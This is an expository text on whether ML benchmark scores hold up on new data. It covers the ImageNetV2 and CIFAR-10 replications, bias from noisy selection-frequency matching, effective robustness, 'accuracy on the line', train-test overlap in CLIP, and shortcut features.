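Later models tend to be more accurate, and they follow more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had increasingly inflated scores, part of each later model's lead would disappear on new images. For example, if the best score on a benchmark rose from 90% to 95% and half of that gain were adaptive overfitting, the gain on equally difficult new images would be only 2.5 points. Plotting new accuracy against original accuracy would then give a slope of 0.5. If the whole gain were overfitting, the slope would be zero.

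In the replications, accuracy gains on the old test sets corresponded to larger gains on the new images, the opposite of what adaptive overfitting would produce. A five-point gain on the old test set corresponded to about 8.5 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 5.6 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drops in accuracy, and that the new images were probably a little harder.

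This is good evidence against a large and growing adaptivity gap, but weaker evidence against a small one. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so when the new images are harder, the gap between old and new scores usually narrows as models improve. The slope can then be above one even if later models have overfitted slightly more than earlier ones. This matters most for CIFAR-10, where many of the old scores were above 95%.

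The design also can't rule out adaptive overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount. If repeated use of the test set had added three percentage points to every CIFAR-10 score, all the models would have shifted sideways on the plot by the same distance, and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new examples drawn at random from the original source.

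AlexNet makes it hard to believe, though, that overfitting inflated all ImageNet scores by the same large amount. The network dates from 2012, the year ImageNet's makers released the final version of the data, so its builders could have inherited few choices from earlier work on those images. Yet its accuracy fell 12.5 points on the new test set, slightly more than that of the best models of 2018.

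A cross-validation experiment also suggests that tuning to the official test set doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The team divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts. For each part in turn, they retrained a model on the other four parts plus the official test set, then scored it on the part they had held out. If developers had fitted their settings to the official test images, the retrained model should have done worse on other images from the same collection. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out parts, against 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on the new one. A similar experiment on ImageNet also found almost no difference between the official validation images and held-out training images. Developers may have tuned their settings to the training images as well, which could have inflated the held-out scores. But it would be surprising if that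 tuning had inflated both scores equally and by enough to explain a fall of nearly nine points.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Recht and colleagues also looked for ordinary causes of the drop in accuracy. About 800 of the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates, which they would have removed under their stricter rules, and most models got nearly all of these right. Leaving them out lowers the score of a model with 93% accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Choosing new hyperparameters for a VGG network raised its score on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at best. Adding half of the new images to the training data barely changed the score on the other half.

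The difference between the old and new images was also hard to detect. A neural network trained to tell the two CIFAR-10 test sets apart was right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the models had found hardest in each set, averaging about 77% accuracy on the old ones and 78% on the new ones. That experiment used only 115 new images, so it can't rule out a small difference for people, but it suggests that whatever made the new images harder for the models mattered much less to people.

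### Selection frequency

The difference most likely came from the human filtering. Recht and colleagues define an image's selection frequency as the share of annotators who accept it as an example of its class. If nine out of ten annotators accept a photograph as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.9. Images of well-defined classes such as "African elephant" mostly score between 0.8 and 1.0. The class "nail" means the metal fastener, but many annotators took it to mean fingernails, so its images score much lower.

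To see how much the filtering matters, the team drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, using a different sampling strategy for each:

- MatchedFrequency copies the spread of selection frequencies among the old validation images, class by class. If half of the old images in a class had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, then five of the ten new ones would too.
- Threshold0.7 takes ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
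- TopImages takes the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequencies.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old validation set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The three averages span about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and some small networks designed to match it. All three sets came from the same website, and the researchers had checked the labels in each. An accuracy figure for "photographs like ImageNet's" therefore means little without a description of how the photographs were filtered.

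The main ImageNet results use MatchedFrequency because it was the closest to the original set. The old validation images had a slightly lower average selection frequency (0.71), so the new images looked slightly clearer to the workers, yet the models lost nearly 12 points of accuracy on them.

### How noisy matching made the new set harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this fall to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would accept it. Matching on a rough measurement can produce a systematic error even if each measurement is as likely to be too high as too low.

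They illustrate this with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. To find matches for the first pile, somebody flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one in a thousand will pass. The chosen coins look identical to the rigged ones on those ten flips, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten. Rechecking the first ten flips can't reveal the problem, because they were used to choose the coins.

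The Flickr pool contained many poor images, whereas ImageNet's images had already been filtered once. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both get eight votes out of ten, the Flickr image is more likely to be a poor one that scored well by chance. Matching images by votes therefore makes the new set's images less clear, on average, than the old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simplified model where true selection frequencies follow Beta distributions, which cover the numbers from 0 to 1 and take their shape from two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The frequencies follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ for images in the candidate pool and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for images in ImageNet, which puts more weight on high frequencies. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the average true frequency is 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet.

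To turn the pool into a copy of ImageNet, a perfect filter would accept each image with a probability proportional to its true frequency $s$. A filter that sees only the votes of $n$ workers accepts it, on average, in proportion to $ns + \alpha$. With ten workers and $\alpha = 2$, that is $10s + 2$. An image with a true frequency of 0.9 should be nine times as likely to pass as one with 0.1, but it is only 11/3, or about 3.7, times as likely. The new set then has the distribution

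$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

With $n = 10$ and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the two weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 71% of the new set follows the intended distribution and the other 29% has the same distribution as the unfiltered candidate pool. The average true frequency is about 57% instead of 60%. Using 40 workers would raise the first weight to 40/44, or about 91%, but no finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

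### Measuring the images again

To test whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on its images and on a sample of the original validation images, using 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 images. In the first measurement, the ImageNetV2 images had averaged two percentage points higher than the originals.

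Both averages were much higher than in the first study. Engstrom and colleagues used only workers with good records, paid them more and put more good images in each grid. The workers didn't know which set an image came from, so these changes shouldn't have favoured the old images.

The original votes show the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the votes for each image and kept the rest for checking. The resulting set had the same average as ImageNet, 0.71, on the five votes used for matching, but its average on the remaining votes was 0.69. Matching with five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes was making the selected images harder.

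They then estimated how accurate the models would be if ImageNetV2's images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the images by their 40-vote frequencies cut the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still a noisy measurement, so this estimate has the same bias on a smaller scale. They corrected for it with the jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by recomputing a result with one observation left out at a time, which reduced the estimated fall to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies behind the votes gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, differences in selection frequency account for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

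The models are still less accurate on ImageNetV2, and anyone with similar photographs should expect the lower scores. But most of the drop comes from images that people are also less likely to accept as matching their labels, so it is now weaker evidence that models fail on data almost identical to the old test set.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected ImageNet line has a slope of 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, compared with the 1.13 that Engstrom and colleagues found before the correction. The new slope still shows no clear sign of diminishing returns, but a slope of 0.92 is now consistent with the data. Over the 26 points between AlexNet and the best model of 2018, a slope that low could mean about two points of extra overfitting.

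Engstrom and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from each possible cause. Some workers accept more images than others regardless of which images they see, and the statistical model does not account for this. Two groups of workers, several years apart, had accepted the old images, while only the later group had to accept the new ones. Distribution shift and adaptive overfitting are other possible causes. Adaptive overfitting may have added almost nothing to the average ImageNet score, and it can't have added much more than 3.6 points unless the new images are easier than the old ones in some other way.

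Anyone building a matched test set should measure the chosen examples again after matching, using measurements that played no part in the choice. If each image already has ten votes, the builder can match on five and check with the other five, without collecting more data. If the check shows a difference, the builder can collect more votes per image or correct the scores for the difference. The same check is needed for any noisy property, such as a difficulty rating, and for matched sets in other fields, including the audio-visual speech test discussed later.

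### Wrong labels and several right answers

Selection frequency doesn't capture everything that makes an image hard to classify. Recht and colleagues told workers to tick a photograph if it contained the named object, whatever else was in it. A picture of a computer mouse on a desk can therefore have a high selection frequency for "mouse", even though a model allowed one guess may reasonably answer "desk". *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to a higher share of images with several valid labels. Matching on selection frequency would not necessarily remove that difference, even with perfect measurements.

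In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in the original validation set. They found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

They estimated the errors in ImageNetV2 indirectly, from images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On the original images, this shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the given label 11.15% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference implies at least 436 wrong labels among 6,801 images. This doesn't show that ImageNetV2 has more wrong labels than the original, because the 4.74% was measured after Volkov and colleagues had corrected the original labels. Some of the 436 may also be images with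 more than one right answer, which the corrected labels allow but ImageNetV2's don't.

Wrong labels are especially common among the images that every model misses. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on both sets. Human relabelling found that, of the images all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label in the original validation set and 67% in ImageNetV2, whose makers had looked at every image. A wrong label lowers the score on either set, so label errors can explain a fall only if the new set has more of them. But they limit how well either set can measure the best models, since a model that gave the right answer for every image would lose points wherever the label was wrong.

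### Replications beyond image classification

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* describes a close replication. The researchers obtained original collection code from SQuAD's makers. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000, using versions from around the time of the original release, and paid workers to write and answer questions through the same interface. They then ran more than 100 existing models on the 7,938 new questions. They scored the models by F1, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

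Old and new scores differed by only 1.5 points on average. The slope of new scores against old was 0.92, so the better models lost slightly more, as they would with adaptive overfitting. But while the best model's score fell from 95.1 to 92.3, human scores on a sample of the questions fell almost equally, from 95.1 to 92.4. Nobody had selected those people for their scores on the old test, so the new questions were probably a little harder, or their reference answers a little less consistent.

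SQuAD also has a development set whose answers are public, and developers had used it heavily to choose between models. Scores on it still closely matched scores on the hidden test set, except for three models whose developers had trained them directly on the development set.

Simulated benchmarks allow a cleaner check because the program that generated the test can generate more of it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for two popular robot-arm tests in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* On one of them, LIBERO, they redrew the starting states and ran 10,000 attempts with each of three systems. Success rates changed by −0.62, +0.30 and −0.14 percentage points, no more than the noise between runs. New draws from the same generator have no distribution gap, so this result is evidence against both the constant and growing forms of adaptive overfitting, at least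 for these three systems.

On the other test, CALVIN, a robot has to complete chains of five tasks. New draws from the official generator changed the average number of completed tasks by at most 0.11. The official test always starts its blocks in the same positions, although the training data covers a range of them. When Jiang and colleagues drew the starting positions from that range, the average for a system called X-VLA fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and the averages for two older systems fell by 0.75 and 0.50. Some of the new positions may be harder, and a system that completes more tasks can lose more. Even so, the systems evidently did better with the benchmark's usual block positions than with others from the same training range. New draws from the official generator could not have revealed this, because they keep the starting positions fixed.

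## Testing on data from other sources and reading the result

A replication uses new data that matches the old test set as closely as possible. In use, a system usually encounters larger differences, such as a scanner from another manufacturer, a camera in a different forest, or drawings instead of the photographs it was trained on. An out-of-distribution test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the data differed and how other systems performed on it.

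A careful evaluation has five steps:

1. Write down what will change when the system is in use. A nature reserve that wants to identify animals in photographs might list new camera positions, infrared pictures taken at night, and animals half hidden by branches.
2. Choose tests that contain those changes. For the reserve, pictures from cameras that supplied no training data are far more useful than sketches of animals.
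3. Check whether the training data already contains the test images, or others of the same kind.
4. Run many other models on both the original test and the new one, to learn how far scores usually fall.
5. Report each test separately, with the number of examples and the number of independent sources, such as cameras or hospitals.

### Choosing a test that contains the expected change

The table compares some widely used image tests. The first three rows start from ImageNet's classes, while WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from real applications.

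| Test | What changes | What a score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Copies of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage, at five strengths | How quickly accuracy falls as one known distortion gets stronger | Accuracy under changes that nobody programmed |
| ObjectNet | New photographs with unusual viewpoints, positions and backgrounds | Whether a model recognises objects outside their usual setting | Which of the changes caused an error |
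| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions; sketches | Whether a model recognises objects without photographic texture | Accuracy on unusual photographs |
| WILDS | Data from hospitals, cameras or years absent from the training data | Accuracy under one real change of source | Accuracy at the next hospital or camera |

ImageNet-C gives the most control because each image is a copy of one in the original set, with the same label, so a fall in accuracy must come from the distortion. But in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial distortions often carried over little or not at all to natural changes, such as a new set of photographs. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*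 (2026), WILDS similarly showed that methods that did very well on artificial tests still lost a lot of accuracy on its data. Developers can also raise an ImageNet-C score by training on similar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues note in *LAION-C* (2025) that some training methods seemed to make models robust only because the altered images they used resembled those in the test.

ObjectNet is more realistic but harder to interpret, because viewpoint, position and background all change together. It also shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compared each model's ObjectNet score with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from those classes alone. Using ImageNet accuracy across all 1,000 classes would have mixed the effect of the new photographs with that of a different set of objects.

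The WILDS datasets come closest to the changes a buyer would worry about. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. In Camelyon17, models judge whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. In iWildCam, the test images come from wildlife cameras that supplied no training data. In FMoW, models are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and each model is scored only on the region of the world where it does worst.

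These tests contain many examples, but often from only a few sources. Even 100,000 tissue patches from one hospital sample only one hospital, just as the brain recordings described earlier sampled only seven people.

Some test sets are hard by design. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while among more accurate models, scores on it rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A is useful for finding failures, but a score of 20% on it doesn't mean that a model will get 80% of the photographs from any natural source wrong.

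### Effective robustness

Suppose a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2, the replication described earlier. To judge whether a fall of eight points is large, one can compare it with what happened to other models. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet results gives the expected score:

$$1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6$$

The model therefore did 3.4 points better than an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues call this surplus effective robustness and define it as

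$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from ordinary models with that original score. They fit $\beta$ after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In the middle of the range, a straight line in percentages is close enough.

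With 10,000 new images and 50,000 old ones, sampling error in the two scores gives the surplus a standard error of about half a point. A surplus of 3.4 points is therefore well beyond chance, but one of 0.5 could easily be luck. A 3.4-point surplus would also have been unusual in 2020. Among accurate models tested on new photographs, the largest surpluses that Taori and colleagues list are 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, all for models trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. More data didn't always help, since a model trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below the line.

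A model with higher effective robustness isn't necessarily the better choice. If a second model scores 85% on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2, it lies almost exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is about zero, but it is still more accurate than the first model on both test sets. Effective robustness mainly interests researchers who want to know whether a training method does more than raise ordinary accuracy.

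For the same reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a developer applies a method to a given model. One of their tests compared accuracy on a chosen video frame with accuracy on the worst of the frames around it. Models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset. But among ResNet-50 models, the same kind of training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. The trained models' accuracy dropped less between the chosen frames and the worst ones because it was already lower on the chosen frames.

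### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models follow a predictable trend. Miller and colleagues looked for such trends in a study of more than 3,000 trained models. They trained varied models on data from one source, then plotted each model's score on data from another source against its score on held-out data from the first. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a line, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line".

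The fit was often very close. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.1% of the variation in scores on CINIC-10, a set with the same ten classes but pictures from ImageNet. On the satellite data, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods lay on the same line as neural networks.

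These figures are for accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $a$. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce a straight line on this scale.

Assume that each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and that difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. It is right half the time when its skill equals the image's difficulty, and 84% of the time when its skill is one unit higher.

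To find its accuracy on the whole test set, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $\tau$. Then $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that $Z < s-\tau$, which is the same as $Z+\tau < s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the classifier's probit scores on two test sets. The first gives its skill as $s = \mu_1 + p_1\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}$. Putting that into the formula for the second gives

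$$p_2 = \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{\text{slope}}\; p_1 \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{\text{offset}}$$

The slope and offset do not depend on a classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope depends only on how much image difficulty varies in each set. The offset is negative when the new images are harder on average.

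For example, suppose both sets have $\sigma = 1$ and the new images are harder by 0.5. The slope is then exactly 1 and the offset is −0.35. Classifiers that score 60%, 80% and 95% on the old set score 46.0%, 68.7% and 90.2% on the new one, so the weakest loses 14 points and the strongest about 5. At 60% and 80%, the results are within half a point of the ImageNet line used above. At 95%, that line gives only 85.3%, five points lower. This is a good reason not to extend a line fitted to percentages beyond the range of the models used to fit it.

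Recht and colleagues stress that they don't mean this as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, so that one number can describe each classifier's skill. If a change of source hurts models that rely on color but not those that rely on outline, two models with equal scores on the old data can have very different scores on the new data.

Miller and colleagues derive a line from different assumptions. In their model, the data themselves are normally distributed, and the shift moves them in a random direction independent of the classifiers. The line can fail if someone picks the direction to hurt particular classifiers, or if extra training data reveals that direction. It can also fail if the shift changes how features vary together, a prediction they tested on CIFAR-10. When they added ordinary random noise to the images, the line explained 44% of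 the variation in scores. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, the line explained 93%.

### Where better scores stop predicting better results

Camelyon17 is a clear exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The models' original scores could not be used to predict which ones would fail. Miller and colleagues found wide variation even after averaging each model over ten training runs.

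Models that score higher on familiar data can even score lower on data from a new source. Teney, Oh and colleagues showed this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting values, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, versions that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers also used a method that pushes models to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of models and a much clearer trade-off.

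Earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. Developers who choose when to stop training by always keeping the version with the best original score may discard the version that works best on new data.

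One possible cause is a shortcut that misleads the model on the new data, and wrong or noisy data can add to the problem. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn a positive relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data into a negative one.

An upward trend across the whole test set can also hide groups of examples for which the trend is downward. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups by training hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recording which new examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to look for a subset of a given size on which models with higher original accuracy had lower accuracy. They checked each subset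 on models that had not been used to select it.

Their largest case involved chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), it was −0.60. The models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disorders of the lining around the lungs.

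Most of a test set can go against the overall trend because correlation ignores the size of each change. Suppose one model replaces another, and accuracy falls from 80% to 79% on 77% of the patients but rises from 60% to 75% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 75.4% to 78.1%, although most patients are in the group where it fell.

The algorithm searched for the worst subsets, so the 77% doesn't estimate how often a better model harms a group chosen in advance. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. In PACS, which covers photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, only about 6% of the new images formed a clearly negative subset. But some of the groups were recognisable, and a developer could have named them beforehand. At one wildlife camera, for instance, the difficult subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining images looked more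 like the training data. The nature reserve in the earlier example should ask for separate scores on pictures like these.

These exceptions also cast doubt on what the tight lines show. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular tests show accuracy on the line because they lack the kind of shift that would lower a model's accuracy if it relied on misleading features. They audited leading datasets and found that most follow the line. On this view, the line partly reflects which tests researchers have built. It is reliable for shifts similar to those already tested, but weak evidence about a shift that breaks a correlation the model depends on.

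### Training data that already contains the change

When ImageNet was the usual training set, drawings were almost certainly unlike anything in a model's training data. That changed with models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a description of each class, without training on ImageNet. It did far better on sketches and paintings than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on photographs. This apparent advance in robustness may instead reflect training on similar images, since the web is full of sketches and paintings.

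The simplest form of overlap is an exact or near copy of a test image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. They found near copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near copies, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

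They then tested whether close matches explained CLIP's results. For every sketch in the test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training data and removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would have scored about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained without the close matches.

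The retrained model had still seen millions of other drawings. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the researchers had removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), the team removed renditions, meaning drawings and other artistic depictions, whatever their subject. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used them to train a classifier to sort the web images. By the classifier's count, at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier training set were renditions, even after the similar images had been removed.

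The team trained new CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual test sets. They cleaned the sets because some that were supposed to contain only renditions, including ImageNet-R, also contained many natural photographs.

| Training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
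| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without drawings in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. The proportion lost hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so the researchers expect the result to hold at larger scales. None of the work discussed here repeats the experiment with the much larger training sets of current models. The result does show that the large gain on drawings came mainly from seeing drawings, even if they showed other objects.

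Varied training photographs seem to have produced the gain on unusual photographs by helping the model with new viewpoints and backgrounds. On a group of tests that included ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the model trained only on natural photographs had about the same effective robustness as one trained on unfiltered web data. However, varied photographs did not make up for a lack of drawings in the training data.

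A model trained on many drawings is a good choice for classifying drawings, and its ImageNet-R score is useful evidence for that purpose, but the score is poor evidence that the model can handle a style missing from its training data. Measuring effective robustness raises a similar problem. The baseline usually comes from models trained on ImageNet alone, so a model may score far above it because it has seen the test's style, not because it can handle new ones. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right if the developer keeps the training data secret.

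ImageNet-C has become dated in the same way, because blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to replace it, using six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They rebuilt images as mosaics of other pictures, covered them with stickers or geometric shapes, split them into bent vertical lines, shifted parts sideways to imitate a digital glitch, or changed their brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They applied these distortions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths and simplified the task to 16 broad classes.

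One large web-trained model correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs. It averaged 57% over the six distortions, but scored 88% on the checkerboard and 25% on the stickers, which shows why results for different changes should be reported separately. The objects were still recognizable in the distorted images, since the same model scored between 67% and 98% on each type after training on such images. As Li and colleagues point out, this training was only a check that the task was possible, and LAION-C can't test how a model handles unfamiliar distortions if the model has trained on them.

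They also tested 19 people in a laboratory and compared the best person with the best of 58 models. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, although people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. This is good evidence that the models' robustness isn't limited to distortions they have seen. But the test pictures are very strange, and a user whose images contain fog or glare needs a test that includes them.

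### Rankings that survive when scores don't

Hardt holds that benchmarks have been better at ranking models than at predicting their accuracy on new data. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Rankings that hold up on new data would help explain how a flawed measurement could still lead researchers to better models.

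The replications support both parts of this view. Scores depended heavily on how people had filtered the photographs, but the order of the models hardly changed. Rankings also held under larger changes in the data. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet scores among ordinary models. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on other image tasks after further training on those tasks.

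The normal-difficulty model shows how this can happen. In this model, accuracy rises with skill $s$ for any $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Changing the test set can therefore raise or lower every score without changing the models' order, provided that one number captures each model's skill. One number does not capture it for Camelyon17 or the hidden X-ray subset.

A strong overall trend also doesn't help much in choosing between models with similar scores, because it may come mostly from the large differences between old and new models. On the new ImageNet images, NASNet-A rose from fourth place to first and the former leader fell to third, but Recht and colleagues measured both at 72.2%. Their ranks are therefore a poor reason to choose one over the other.

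Differences in training data are a more serious limit. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list results for two CLIP models with the same design, one trained by OpenAI and the other on LAION-400M:

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% | 21.6% | 43.9% |

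The two models have almost the same ImageNet score, but the LAION model is seven points ahead on sketches and ten points behind on ImageNet-A, so neither is more robust in general. In the ImageNet era, most competing models had been trained on the same images, which probably made their rankings unusually stable. Hardt's warning about the unknown training data of language models applies here too.

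Even when the ranking of models is perfectly stable, the best one may not be good enough. Checking that takes data from the place where the system will work. A modest sample can rule out a bad choice. With 400 independent examples and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% interval extends about 4.6 points either way. Software can estimate accuracy on new data without labels, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when groups within the data have strong misleading correlations. Unexpected failures are most likely in those cases, so there is no good substitute for labelling some of the new examples.

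## Finding out what the system relies on

A poor score on data from another hospital or camera doesn't show which features the system was using. The system may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the original data but not in the new data. The original test set can't expose a shortcut because a random split leaves the link between the feature and the label about equally strong in the training and test sets.

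Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background matches the animal in 90% of the photographs, with grass for cows and sand for camels. A classifier that uses only the background is right whenever the two match, so it scores 90% on the test set. On new photographs where half of each kind stand on grass, it scores 50%. If 90% of the cows stand on sand and 90% of the camels on grass, it scores 10%.

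Reliance on one cue is harder to detect when a network combines several. Suppose the animal's shape is clear in 80% of the photographs, whatever the background. One classifier uses the shape when it is clear and the background when it isn't. If a share $q$ of the backgrounds match, its accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2q$. A second classifier ignores the background and guesses when the shape is unclear, so its accuracy is 90% for any value of $q$.

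| Backgrounds that match the animal | Background only | Shape, otherwise background | Shape, otherwise a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 82% | 90% |

A developer who chooses by test score will pick the classifier that uses backgrounds. That is the right choice for photographs from the original source, but a bad one for photographs where the link between background and label is reversed.

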